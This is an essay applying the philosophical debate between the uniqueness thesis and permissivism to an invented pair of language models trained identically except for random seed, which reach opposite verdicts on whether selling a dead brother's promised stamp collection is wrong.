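# Can two AI models trained on the same data rationally reach different moral verdicts?

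## Two training runs on one corpus and the terms needed to judge them

Two language models can learn from the same text, by the same procedure, and still answer a moral question differently. Whether both answers can be rational is a new case of an older dispute in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. Defenders of the uniqueness thesis hold that a body of evidence allows at most one rational opinion on any question, while permissivists hold that it sometimes allows more. Another view is that language models have no beliefs, in which case neither model has anything that could be called rational.

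The example from here on is an invented pair. A developer trains a model from scratch; call this Run A. The developer then changes one number, the random seed, and trains again; call this Run B. The corpus, the design of the network and the training settings stay the same. Afterwards each model gets the same question. A woman promised her brother that she would keep his stamp collection together. He has died, nobody else knew of the promise, and selling the stamps one by one would harm nobody. Would it be wrong to sell them? On a scale from 0 to 1, Run A has a confidence of 0.80 that it would be wrong, and Run B has 0.31. Made to choose, Run A answers "wrong" and Run B answers "permissible". All these figures are fictitious. ("Run A" will do for the finished model as well as for the process that made it.)

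### What a seed is

A corpus is the text that a model learns from. The Pile, for example, holds about 300 billion tokens of English documents, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model is a network of simple connected units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an algorithm adjusts these weights during training when the model makes mistakes.

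Software first sets the network's weights to random numbers, called the starting weights, and at that point the model can do nothing useful. In pretraining, the software shuffles the corpus, cuts it into sequences and feeds them to the network in batches. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then moves on to the next batch. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use for answering questions. Post-training then trains it to answer them, using a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as sample answers and ratings of one answer against another.

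Recent pipelines have more than these two stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, describes training as a chain in which each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint (its saved weights). Post-training therefore starts from weights that the seed has already helped to shape.

The random choices in a training run come from a generator, a piece of arithmetic that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long string of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same string. In a training run, the string mainly determines the starting weights and the order in which the data arrives. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) carried out 45 new training runs for *PolyPythias*, with nine new seeds at each of five model sizes and the same data, code and settings every time. The resulting models agree with one another only moderately on multiple-choice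 questions. The training software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so a new seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order. An obituary that shares a sequence with a recipe in one run may share one with a court judgment in another.

The seed itself carries no information about promises or the dead. It might be 7 for Run A and 8 for Run B.

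Why should it matter, then, if both models go through all the same documents in the end? *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) gives the conditions under which two models from one dataset can disagree: training has a random element, and the class of models is not convex. A class is convex if averaging the outputs of any two models in it always gives another model in it. Suppose that two models, f₁ and f₂, tie for the lowest squared error that their class allows, and yet give different outputs. The error of their average is

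error((f₁ + f₂)/2) = ½ error(f₁) + ½ error(f₂) − ¼ × the mean of (f₁ − f₂)²

which is lower than the error of either. In a convex class that is a contradiction, because the average would belong to the class and beat its two best members. There can be no such tie. Neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, so the average may be out of reach, and models that are about equally good on the data can differ in what they output. Which of them a developer gets depends on chance.

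Saying that the two runs "differ only in seed" is a slight idealisation. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) points out that two runs with the same software seed can produce different models, because the hardware adds randomness that the code cannot control. In the example, this randomness can be counted as part of the seed, since both are chance. The two runs also have to share their post-training material, which is harder to arrange than it sounds, since some of it may come from each model's own outputs.

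Pairs like this are rare because training is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers limit repeat runs even for models of modest size. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for its main experiments because computing power was limited, and uses three seeds only for the configuration most important to its conclusions. A user who reads a leading model's moral answer will therefore almost never be able to look up how a second model trained on the same data would have answered.

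### Verdicts and replies

A language model produces probabilities for the next token, software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently, calling the sale wrong in one reply and permissible in another. The software generates the random numbers for these draws when the model is used, independently of the training seed.

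A moral verdict here means the answer a model keeps giving across many samples and rewordings of the question. One reply from Run A and one contrary reply from Run B would therefore show very little about whether their verdicts differ. The share of replies that give an answer is also different from the model's confidence in that answer. A model could answer "wrong" in all of 1,000 replies and report a confidence of 0.80 each time.

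Both runs must also get the same prompt and have the same access to tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing role for learning at the time of use, in addition to learning during training. If Run A could search the web for essays on promises to the dead and Run B could not, their disagreement would be unsurprising. In the example, both runs see the same words and neither has tools.

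### Credence, total evidence and rational attitudes

A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that represents a person's subjective confidence in a proposition, as defined in *Permissivism* (Smith 2023), a survey of the debate. A coarser classification has only three options: believing a proposition, disbelieving it (believing that it is false) and suspending judgment. Credences and these three states are all doxastic attitudes, where "doxastic" means "to do with belief".

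An agent's total evidence is everything it has that bears on whether the claim is true. Feldman (2007), in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, gives an example that shows why the word "total" matters. Early and Late both watch the six o'clock news and hear that it will rain tomorrow. Early goes to bed, but Late stays up and hears a revised forecast with no rain. In the morning they disagree, and both are reasonable. Nobody in the uniqueness debate finds this puzzling, because Late has evidence that Early lacks. Reasonable disagreement is puzzling only when both sides have the same total evidence.

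In this debate, a rational attitude is one that the agent's evidence adequately supports. Feldman sets aside two other ordinary senses of the word. In the first, a belief is reasonable because it is useful. A hostage may be more likely to survive if he believes he will go free, and one could call his belief reasonable for that reason, however well or badly the evidence supports it. In the second, weaker sense, any belief is reasonable as long as the believer is trying to be sensible and makes no glaring mistake.

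A rational verdict need not be true. People in antiquity may have been justified in believing that the Earth was flat, and misleading evidence can make a false belief rational for anyone. If the question about the stamps has a correct answer, at most one of the two verdicts is correct. Permissivists can accept this because they claim only that both models might be rational, whereas relativists claim that both might be right.

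### The uniqueness thesis

Feldman introduced the thesis under that name. He wrote that the evidence can justify no more than one of several competing propositions, and "at most one attitude toward any particular proposition". Roger White took up the thesis in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005), and Smith dates the present debate from that paper. White had read Feldman's essay before it was published, which is why White's paper has the earlier date. In White's wording, a person's total evidence fixes "a unique rational doxastic attitude that one can take to any proposition".

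These are not the same claim, as Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, noticed. Feldman's has two parts, one about what evidence does for propositions and one about what it does for attitudes. White's is about what a person may think. Titelbaum and Kopec sort the material into three theses:

- **Propositional Uniqueness.** Given any body of evidence and any proposition, the evidence as a whole justifies the proposition, or its negation, or neither.
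- **Attitudinal Uniqueness.** The evidence as a whole justifies at most one of belief, disbelief and suspension of judgment.
- **Personal Uniqueness.** Any agent with that total evidence may rationally take at most one attitude to the proposition.

Each has a counterpart for credences, with a specific degree of support or confidence in place of the three-way choice.

Under Propositional Uniqueness, whether evidence supports a proposition depends only on the evidence and the proposition, not on who is reasoning or how. This can look too weak to deny, but Titelbaum and Kopec reject it. They think that, outside strict deduction, evidence often supports a conclusion only relative to a method of reasoning, or set of epistemic standards, meaning an agent's way of getting from evidence to conclusions.

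One can also give up Personal Uniqueness and keep the other two. Suppose some evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.7. It seems harsh to call a thinker irrational for having a credence of 0.68. A philosopher who allows that much slack already accepts more than one permissible credence, even though the evidence still supports a single number. This is an easy way to become a permissivist, but it doesn't help with the stamps, because no single number is close to both 0.80 and 0.31.

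The uniqueness thesis allows at most one rational attitude to a proposition on the same evidence, so both runs can be wrong. If the corpus supports a credence of 0.55, then by this thesis one run's credence is too high and the other's is too low. An agent may also have no attitude to a proposition, perhaps because it has never considered it, without violating any of the three theses. This possibility is relevant to the view that language models have no beliefs.

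### Permissivism and its forms

Permissivism is the denial of uniqueness. Jackson and LaFore stress in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence* that uniqueness is a universal claim and permissivism an existential one. Permissivism is therefore true if there is even one permissive case, meaning a body of evidence that allows two rational attitudes to a single proposition. So the truth of permissivism would not by itself show that Run A and Run B are both rational. We would also have to show that theirs is a permissive case.

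Moderate permissivists allow rational attitudes to the same evidence to differ somewhat, such as credences of 0.60 and 0.70. Extreme permissivists hold that the same evidence can permit one agent to believe a proposition and another to disbelieve it. Where the example falls depends on how much confidence belief requires. At a threshold of 0.65, Run A believes that the sale is wrong, while Run B, whose credence that it is not wrong is 0.69, disbelieves it. At 0.75, Run A still believes it but Run B suspends judgment. At 0.90, both suspend judgment and differ only in their credences. But whatever the threshold, the two credences lie on opposite sides of 0.5 and the verdicts are opposite, so a defence of both models has to come close to extreme permissivism.

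Interpersonal permissivism is the view that different agents with the same evidence can rationally hold different attitudes. Intrapersonal permissivism is the stronger view that more than one attitude can be rational for a single agent with the same evidence. Run A and Run B are separate models with different weights, so the interpersonal view fits them naturally. The intrapersonal view would add that Run A, just as it is, could have held the opposite verdict equally rationally.

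Jackson and LaFore draw a related distinction between what an agent's evidence permits and what the agent's whole situation permits. The evidence alone might permit more than one attitude, while the evidence together with the agent's epistemic standards permits only one. In that case, the corpus alone would not require 0.80, but the corpus together with Run A's way of weighing it might. A permissivist needs only this weaker claim. The stronger claim, that two attitudes can both be permitted even given every relevant fact about the agent, is more controversial.

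Last, a permissive case is acknowledged if the believer knows that it is one. Feldman asks two questions. Can two people who are equally well placed and have shared their evidence disagree and both be reasonable? And can one of them keep her own belief while thinking the other is reasonable? A philosopher can answer yes to the first and no to the second. So far, Run A has no information about Run B, so if theirs is a permissive case, it is unacknowledged. It would become acknowledged if somebody showed Run A the verdict from Run B and Run A judged that verdict rational too.

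### Why a jury is a poor test

The standard example of rational disagreement is a jury. In a passage that both Feldman and Smith quote, Gideon Rosen writes that reasonable people can obviously disagree over the same body of evidence. When a jury splits in a hard case, he argues, the split alone does not show that any juror is being unreasonable. The example is weaker evidence for permissivism than it looks, though many readers find it convincing.

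The jurors have heard the same witnesses but led different lives. One has worked in a shop and has a view about how often people misremember faces; another has a cousin in the police. These differences bear on whether to trust a witness, so they belong to the jurors' total evidence, and the jurors are in the same position as Early and Late. A defender of uniqueness can agree that all the jurors are rational. Feldman grants that in any realistic case a person's total evidence is long and complex, and much of it is hard to put into words. *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* (2013), a reply to Feldman, goes further and calls completely shared evidence unrealistic in religious disputes, because people with different starting points will usually differ even over what the evidence is.

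Smith takes a second problem with the jury example from Nathan Ballantyne. Philosophers tend to describe the people in these stories as thoughtful and competent, and readers may be responding to that. But a generally reasonable person can sometimes hold an unreasonable belief, so judging that these people are reasonable is not the same as judging that both of their beliefs are rational in this case.

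Run A and Run B should provide a cleaner test than two jurors, because they have no personal experience outside the corpus. The corpus is a finite set of files, and anyone with access can check, byte by byte, that both runs used the same one. The same files may not amount to the same evidence if they arrive in a different order, but the data is at least on record, whereas nobody can list everything a juror has seen and heard.

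Most philosophers side with the permissivists on the general question. Bourget and Chalmers' *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* covers the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, including whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 995 answered that question, of whom 70.15% accepted or leaned towards permissivism, 19.40% accepted or leaned towards non-permissivism, and 10.45% gave some other answer. Another 157 skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough. The question concerns interpersonal permissivism, since it is about two people, but it doesn't specify how far apart they may be. A philosopher who would accept 0.60 against 0.70, but not 0.80 against 0.31, could therefore choose the same answer as an extreme permissivist.

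## The case that at most one run can be rational

The most obvious reason why Run A and Run B could not both be rational is that their shared evidence supports at most one verdict. A large corpus contains much that bears on the stamps, from sermons on keeping one's word to court rulings that let a promise lapse, and single items in it support opposite verdicts. But the corpus as a whole cannot favour both the claim that the sale is wrong and the claim that it is permissible. Roger White built an argument for uniqueness on this idea.

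### The argument from support

Tokhadze (2022), in *Extreme Permissivism Revisited*, sets out White's argument in three premises:

1. If a body of evidence supports a claim, it does so necessarily. The same evidence could not have supported something else.
2. No body of evidence supports both a claim and its negation.
3. Believing a claim is rational exactly when one's total evidence supports it.

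Suppose Run A is rational in believing that the sale is wrong. Then the corpus supports that claim (third premise). What the corpus supports does not depend on who is reasoning from it (first premise), so it supports the claim for Run B too. It therefore does not support the opposite claim (second premise), and Run B is irrational if it believes that claim (third premise).

The first premise can look plainly false, because a fuel gauge that reads "full" supports the conclusion that the tank is full, but not for a driver who knows that the needle is stuck. White answers that this driver has different evidence from one who doesn't know about the fault. Once the evidence includes everything a driver knows about the gauge, it is hard to see how the same evidence could have supported another conclusion.

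Some permissivists, such as Titelbaum and Kopec, still reject the premise because they hold that support is relative to a method of reasoning. White's argument has little force against them, since it starts from the assumption that support is not relative in this way.

Tokhadze tries to reach the conclusion from less. The repair uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a credence on new evidence, in its odds form:

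odds on H after learning E = [P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not-H)] × odds on H before

Odds are a credence divided by one minus that credence, so a credence of 0.80 is odds of 4 to 1. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The evidence affects the odds only through this ratio. In Tokhadze's medical example, a rash appears in 90% of patients who have a certain skin disease and in 10% of those who do not, so the ratio is 9. Two doctors can agree on this ratio but disagree about how common the disease is. If one person in 1,000 has it, the rash raises the probability from 0.001 to only about 0.009.

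Tokhadze's principle, Relational Objectivity, says that whether the ratio is above 1 does not depend on who is reasoning. It does not fix the exact ratio or the starting odds. Suppose two agents share all their evidence and have both suspended judgment on a claim. They then learn something new, and one comes to believe the claim while the other comes to disbelieve it. The new evidence could be a reason for the first agent to start believing only if it raised that agent's credence, so for that agent the ratio must have been above 1. By the same reasoning, it must have been below 1 for the second agent. The principle does not allow the ratio to differ between them in this way, so at least one of them has responded irrationally.

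So if both runs would have been undecided about the stamps before seeing the corpus, the corpus cannot rationally have taken one up to 0.80 and the other down to 0.31. But they may have started with different credences. Suppose the corpus is twice as probable if the sale is wrong as it is if the sale is not wrong. An agent who started at 0.67 then ends at 0.80, and one who started at 0.18 ends at about 0.31. Tokhadze's argument does not rule out that pair. Tokhadze accepts a milder case of the same kind, in which two detectives start with different credences in a suspect's guilt, and after the same new clue one believes the suspect is guilty while the other still suspends judgment.

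The principle is also less secure than the medical example suggests. "The sale is not wrong" is a catch-all that covers many views, including that promises lapse at death and that a promise binds only if breaking it hurts somebody. How probable the evidence is on a catch-all depends on how one divides one's credence among the views it covers. Tokhadze illustrates this with a coin that lands heads eight times out of ten. The probability of that result is about 0.04 if the coin is fair, but depends on the bias if it is unfair. Somebody who thinks that unfair coins land heads 80% of the time gets 0.30 and should become less confident that this coin is fair, while somebody who thinks they land heads 20% of the time gets 0.00007 and should become more confident that it is.

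Tokhadze answers that where nothing objective settles the direction, it is irrational either to believe or to disbelieve on that evidence. Both runs' verdicts would then be irrational, at least if they amount to beliefs. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a principle presented as modest, and a permissivist who thinks that either way of dividing one's credence is reasonable has little reason to accept it.

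### New evidence and starting points

White gives an example about belief-inducing pills, which concerns chance, and a separate argument about what happens when new evidence arrives. Suppose Ada and Ben have read the same file on whether a painting is genuine and rationally reach credences of 0.6 and 0.4 that it is. A laboratory test then gives a result that is 2.25 times as probable if the painting is genuine as if it is not. Ada's odds rise from 1.5 to 3.375, so her credence becomes 0.77. Ben's odds rise from 0.67 to 1.5, so his credence becomes 0.60.

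So 0.60 is a rational credence for someone who has read the file and seen the test. But Ada already had that credence before seeing the test, so it is unclear why she must change it. If she ignores the test, she keeps a credence that is rational for Ben on exactly the same evidence. Yet ignoring relevant evidence is clearly irrational, and White attributes this problem to the assumption that both of them were rational to begin with.

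Permissivists reply that rational updating constrains how people change their opinions from their own starting points. Ada thought the painting was more likely genuine than not, and that the test result was more than twice as probable if it was genuine as if it wasn't. Staying at 0.60 would clash with those opinions. But 0.60 fits Ben's opinions, so he can rationally end there even though she can't.

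That reply to the argument seems to succeed, but it depends on Ada being bound to her own starting point. If she could drop it and adopt Ben's, she could stay at 0.60. Greco and Hedden, in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology* (2016), note that permissivists have been careful to deny that anyone may switch standards arbitrarily like this. The dispute is then about the starting points themselves.

### One correct starting point

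Ada's hypothetical prior is what would be left without everything she has learned, namely the credences that represent her way of reasoning before she has any evidence. Nobody needs to have actually been in that state. The idea lets us separate what the evidence contributes to an opinion from what the reasoner contributes.

Objective Bayesianism, in the strict form that matters here, is the claim that there is exactly one correct hypothetical prior. Call it P. An agent whose total evidence is E should then have, in any claim H, the credence

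P(H given E) = P(H and E) ÷ P(E)

and since there is one P, there is one answer. Greco and Hedden describe a version that draws on Timothy Williamson's work. In it, an agent's evidence is everything the agent knows, and its credences should match the "evidential probabilities" of claims on that evidence. If such probabilities exist, uniqueness follows. Subjective Bayesians, by contrast, accept any prior that obeys the probability axioms. They would let Ada and Ben each keep theirs.

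It is hard to say what P is. An old proposal is to spread credence evenly over the possibilities, but the result depends on how one describes them. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. Spreading credence evenly over lengths gives a probability of one half that the next cube has a side of 1 centimetre or less. Spreading it evenly over volumes, which run up to 8 cubic centimetres, gives one eighth.

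Few Bayesians hold that only one prior is rational. Tokhadze notes that even Jon Williamson, a present-day objective Bayesian, grants that some evidence permits more than one credence. A defender of uniqueness can still say that there is a correct prior P, although nobody can write it down. In that case, objective Bayesianism makes the uniqueness thesis precise but gives no new reason to believe it.

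### Why people call beliefs rational

In *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016) report Thomas Kelly's objection to all of White's arguments. Kelly thinks they refute, at best, intrapersonal permissivism, which leaves open whether two agents, such as Run A and Run B, can rationally differ. Dogramaci and Horowitz therefore offer an argument that addresses disagreement between two agents.

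The argument starts from the fact that people call one another's beliefs sensible or stupid. This practice presumably does some good, and the good probably has something to do with truth, since so much of what anyone knows comes from other people. But people do not simply praise whatever is reliable. Laurence BonJour's imaginary clairvoyant has reliable hunches but no reason to trust them, and most philosophers call the resulting beliefs irrational. This leaves open what the practice is for.

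Dogramaci and Horowitz answer that praise and criticism push people towards one shared set of reliable rules for forming beliefs. Anyone who shares the rules can act as an "epistemic surrogate" for the others, reporting what they would have concluded from the same evidence. If a colleague looks into Bob's office and says he is there, one can trust the report as much as one's own eyes. Likewise, other people can rely on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without working through it. If permissivism were true, a rational stranger might be using different rules, so one would have to check the stranger's track record before relying on what the stranger says. They conclude that uniqueness best explains why promoting rationality is worth the effort.

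A user who asks Run A about the stamps may want such a surrogate, one that has processed far more text than any person could read and reports what that text supports. If Run B is equally rational and gives the opposite verdict, knowing that a model is rational does not assure the user that its verdict is the one the text supports.

Greco and Hedden propose a rule based on a similar idea. Anyone who judges another person's belief rational, and has no relevant evidence that the person lacks, is committed to adopting that belief. A user who judged both runs rational would then have to adopt credences of 0.80 and 0.31 at the same time. They make a parallel argument about planning. Robinson Crusoe has nobody on his island to defer to, but he still needs to plan how confident to be that any berries he finds are poisonous. If judging a response rational means planning to have it, anyone who judges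 two conflicting responses rational has a plan that cannot be carried out.

Thorstad (2018), in *Permissive metaepistemology*, replies that these rules confuse what is permitted with what is required. A rescuer who has time to save only one of two drowning men may save either, but it does not follow that a moral rescuer saves both. Similarly, one should adopt a credence that the evidence requires, and where the evidence permits several, one should adopt one of them, so no contradiction arises. Thorstad also disputes the claim about testimony. When several researchers with similar habits of thought are already working on a problem, another of the same kind adds little. A moderate variety of rules can therefore get a community to the truth faster, which improves its testimony.

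The distinction between permitted and required removes the contradiction, but it gives the user of the two runs no guidance. Greco and Hedden had already raised that objection to an earlier proposal, under which people defer only to those who share their standards. A permissivist who does this defers neither to irrational people nor to rational people with other standards, so in this respect she treats the two groups alike. The benefits of divided research also support divided belief less than they seem to, because a laboratory can assign a team to each of two hypotheses without anyone having to believe either.

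Sophie Horowitz gives a related argument about accuracy. Suppose that any credence from 0.30 to 0.80 were rational on the corpus. Run A, whose credence is 0.80, should expect a credence x to have a larger squared error than its own, by (x − 0.80)². That difference is 0.0025 for an irrational credence of 0.85 and 0.24 for Run B's supposedly rational 0.31. Run A would therefore expect an irrational credence to be much more accurate than a rational one, which makes it hard to explain why being rational is good. Under uniqueness, a rational agent expects the rational credence, its own, to be the most accurate. Thorstad answers that this last step is circular. If any property, however silly, picks out a single set of credences, agents with those credences will expect them to be the most accurate, so their expectation is no reason to value the property.

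Schoenfield, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, describes the argument over the purpose of rational evaluation as having reached "a kind of impasse" and suggests that, on some views, the disagreement is close to merely verbal. Part of the difficulty is that even if a single standard would be more useful, that would not by itself show that the evidence supplies one.

### Where permissive cases would begin and end

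Permissivists often point out that they have less to prove, because one permissive case is enough to refute uniqueness. Forrester replies in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* that anyone who says only some cases are permissive should be able to explain how they differ from the rest. Within a permissive case, there must also be an explanation of why some attitudes are rational and others are not. If credences from 0.6 to 0.8 are permissible, for example, there must be a reason why 0.800001 is not. Permissivists often say that evidence can be too thin to single out one credence, but their view implies that the same evidence determines the exact upper and lower limits of the permissible range.

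Forrester finds only one permissivist theory with a principled answer, subjective Bayesianism, which permits every coherent set of credences. But under this theory, someone with all the ordinary evidence and a suitable prior could rationally be nearly certain that the moon is made of cheese. Most permissivists want to exclude such priors, and say that only some epistemic standards are reasonable. Forrester replies that the same question then arises about the standards, since these permissivists must explain why a reasoner may give simplicity a certain weight against explanatory power but not slightly more.

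Permissivists could also say that the borders of the permissible range are vague, or that they are sharp but unknown. Against vagueness, Forrester argues that if one attitude is clearly permissible and another only arguably so, one should take the clearly permissible one, which makes the other impermissible. This moves rather quickly from "safer" to "required". The objection to unknown borders is better. If permissivists say the edge of the range looks blurred because people don't know where the borders are, it would be simpler to suppose that there is one rational credence and people don't know which it is. That would explain why there appears to be a range at all.

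Jackson's *The Case for Epistemic Options*, a draft book chapter from 2026, begins to explain where permissive cases arise. She proposes that they arise where the evidence is complex and of different kinds. One of her examples is a football team deciding whether to draft a quarterback. His statistics are superb, but film of his games shows him hesitating when a play breaks down, and the scouts disagree about his character. She contrasts this with a fair coin, where the evidence for heads exactly matches the evidence for tails, so the probability of heads is 0.5 and one should suspend judgment. The evidence about the quarterback instead gives the claim that he will succeed only an imprecise probability, a wide interval extending on both sides of 0.5. Jackson holds that belief, disbelief and suspension are then all rational.

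She lists ethics among the likely places to look, and the stamp case fits her description well. Sermons, contract law, novels and letters to advice columns all bear on promises to the dead, and there is no common scale for weighing them.

This answers the question of which cases are permissive, but only in outline, since complexity comes in degrees and a border has to fall somewhere. It does less to explain how permissive they are. Defenders of uniqueness can also use the wide interval to support their own view. Greco and Hedden suggest that where several ways of weighing the evidence seem reasonable, the one rational attitude may be an imprecise credence that includes them all. On this view, if the corpus supports the whole range from 0.30 to 0.80, Run A and Run B are both irrational, because each has settled on one number that the evidence does not single out. Jackson considers the simpler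 proposal that one should suspend judgment in such cases, and objects that it would forbid beliefs about most complicated or controversial matters, though some defenders of uniqueness would accept that.

Defenders of uniqueness also have something to explain. If the corpus warrants a credence of exactly 0.55, they must say why it does not warrant 0.551. A correct prior would explain this, but nobody has produced one. Permissivists still have to meet Forrester's demand for an explanation, but the demand does not show that they cannot.

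### Which run went wrong

If uniqueness is true, both credences are irrational unless the corpus warrants exactly 0.80 or exactly 0.31, so a defender of uniqueness should expect both to be irrational. Belief and disbelief can also both be unreasonable. In an example of Feldman's, a detective has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did, and knows that only one of them can be guilty. The detective should suspend judgment. If the corpus has similarly balanced evidence about promises to the dead, it is unreasonable to believe either that the sale is wrong or that it is permissible.

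The thesis provides no method for finding the rational answer, so we can't use it to tell which run erred. Learning the moral truth would not tell us either, because a rational belief can be false. Dogramaci and Horowitz offer a rule of thumb for working out what is rational given some evidence, which is to ask what you would believe if you had it. Run A would get 0.80 by that method and Run B would get 0.31. A human judge could not check these answers by reading the corpus, because reading one the size of the Pile at 250 words a minute would take well over a thousand years. A developer could train fifty more runs and might find that their credences cluster around 0.55, which would make 0.80 look odd. But all the runs would share a network design and a training method, and a bias in either could shift the whole cluster.

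The charge of irrationality is also milder than it sounds. Both runs might be coherent, and Greco and Hedden grant that uniqueness is false if rationality means only coherence. They use "rational" for the most reasonable response to the evidence, and they distinguish falling short of that ideal from being less rational than most people. A juror can fall short of it without being anything like a conspiracy theorist. Dogramaci and Horowitz compare the ideal to the top mark on an essay, which a teacher should keep hard to get even though almost nobody gets it.

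On this view, a model whose credence is off by a few hundredths has made a mistake, but a negligible one. But if the corpus warrants a credence of 0.55, counting both runs as close enough requires a tolerance of 0.25 in each direction, a range that covers half the scale and includes opposite verdicts. Someone who called every credence in that range good enough, but only one truly rational, would disagree with a permissivist mainly about the word "rational".

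## The case that both runs can be rational

Both runs can be rational only if the same corpus can lead to two verdicts without either run making a mistake. Most permissivists explain this by something about the agent, such as its way of reasoning, its aims or the questions it asks. Others think that the evidence sometimes permits several attitudes and that nothing else settles which one to take. Some of these proposals would allow Run A to believe that the sale is wrong while Run B suspends judgment. Fewer would allow the two runs to reach opposite verdicts, as they do here.

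### Support as a relation between three things

Titelbaum and Kopec hold that whether evidence supports a claim depends on the method of reasoning, just as whether the post office is to the left of the church depends on where you are standing. There is no further fact about which side the post office is on.

Titelbaum argues for this view from a puzzle about the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. People who expect emeralds first examined in 2101 to be green therefore treat "green" as a better guide to new cases than "grue". A single correct support relation would have to favour some predicates in this way. But agents could not learn from experience which predicates it favours, because they would need to know that before they could tell what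 any experience supports. So either agents cannot tell what their evidence supports, or they know the right predicates without any evidence. Titelbaum would rather give up the single relation than accept either.

The stamps raise a similar problem. Nearly all the broken promises that people condemn in a large corpus are promises to the living, so they fit the rules "breaking a promise is wrong" and "breaking a promise to a living person is wrong" equally well. A model that learns the broader rule will call the sale wrong, while one that learns the narrower rule may call it permissible. A defender of uniqueness can answer that reason alone shows that some predicates are better than others. That is believable for an obviously contrived predicate like "grue", but neither rule about promises is contrived in that way.

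This version of permissivism allows opposite beliefs. A trained network also has a regular way of getting from text to answers. But to defend both runs, a permissivist would have to show that they do this in different ways and that both ways are rational.

### Two starting points and one corpus

Subjective Bayesianism represents an agent's method of assessing evidence as a hypothetical prior. Evidence E supports a claim H for that agent when P(H given E) is greater than P(H) under that prior. On this view, more than one prior is rational, so the same evidence can support a claim for one agent and count against it for another.

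Suppose that Run A's hypothetical prior gives the claim that the sale is wrong a credence of 0.5, and Run B's gives it 0.1. Both treat the corpus as four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds by this likelihood ratio gives:

Run A: 4 × (0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 4, which is a credence of 0.80

Run B: 4 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 0.44, which is a credence of 0.31

Neither run's credences in the example break a rule of probability. Both runs treat the corpus as evidence that the sale is wrong, so they satisfy Tokhadze's principle that evidence counts in the same direction for everyone. Run B answers "permissible" only because its initial credence that the sale was wrong was so low.

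More evidence of the same kind would close the gap. Count the corpus as one item, and suppose that other items follow, each independent of the rest and each with a ratio of 4:

| Items of evidence | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.877 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.991 |

The verdicts already agree after the second item. Bayesians often appeal to such convergence when critics complain that permissivism leaves scientific agreement unexplained. John Earman, whom Titelbaum and Kopec quote, objected that convergence as more evidence comes in does not explain why people agree about the evidence they have now.

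Convergence makes the two runs harder to defend, because a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens should contain far more than one item's worth of evidence. The starting points can still affect the final verdicts if most of the evidence cancels out. For example, 501 items with a ratio of 4 and 500 with a ratio of ¼ leave a net ratio of 4. They can also matter if few of the items are independent, since a thousand reprints of one sermon provide little more evidence than a single copy. Both are possible for a question as obscure as the stamps. If the corpus contains plenty of independent evidence on one side of a question, different starting points would do little to justify opposite verdicts.

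The table also assumes that both runs interpret each item the same way. Suppose the items are sermons urging people to keep their promises to the dead. Run A treats them as the judgment of people who have thought about the matter. Run B treats them as a sign that most people feel no such obligation, since preachers seldom urge what everybody already does, and it counts that lack of feeling as evidence that the obligation doesn't exist. Suppose Run B therefore assigns each sermon four times as high a probability if the sale is not wrong as if it is. Five sermons then lower Run B's probability that the sale is wrong from 0.1 to about 0.0001, while they raise Run A's to 0.999. The additional evidence has moved the two runs further apart. A subjective Bayesian who accepts every coherent prior has to allow this, because the likelihoods are part of the hypothetical prior, but Tokhadze's principle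 forbids it.

Subjective Bayesianism therefore allows one run to believe a claim that the other disbelieves, and puts almost no limit on how far apart their credences can be. It is less clear that a training run has a hypothetical prior. One can always work backwards from a final credence to a prior that fits. The earlier pair of priors, 0.67 and 0.18 with a likelihood ratio of 2, fits almost as well, so the fit is no evidence that either run reasoned from such a prior. A better test would be to show both models the same new letter about a promise to a dead relative. If Run A moves from 0.80 to 0.89 and Run B from 0.31 to 0.47, the odds have doubled for both, as one would expect from models with different priors but the same likelihoods. If the size of the change depends on trivial details of wording, it would be hard to attribute a stable prior to the model.

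### Aims and attitudes to risk

William James pointed out in 1896 that believers have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. Someone who believes nothing makes no errors but gains no truths either. Thomas Kelly based an argument for permissivism on this, and Richard Pettigrew, in *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)*, explains how to make it precise. Let a true belief be worth R, let a false one cost W, and let suspending judgment be worth 0. If the evidence gives a claim a probability of r, the expected value of believing it is

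rR − (1 − r)W

which is above zero when r is greater than W ÷ (R + W).

Suppose the corpus makes it 0.70 probable that the sale is wrong. If an agent considers a false belief 1.5 times as bad as a true belief is good, it needs a probability above 0.60 to believe a claim, so it believes that the sale is wrong. If an agent considers a false belief four times as bad, it needs a probability above 0.80, so it suspends judgment. Each attitude is best by that agent's own values, even though the corpus supports only one probability.

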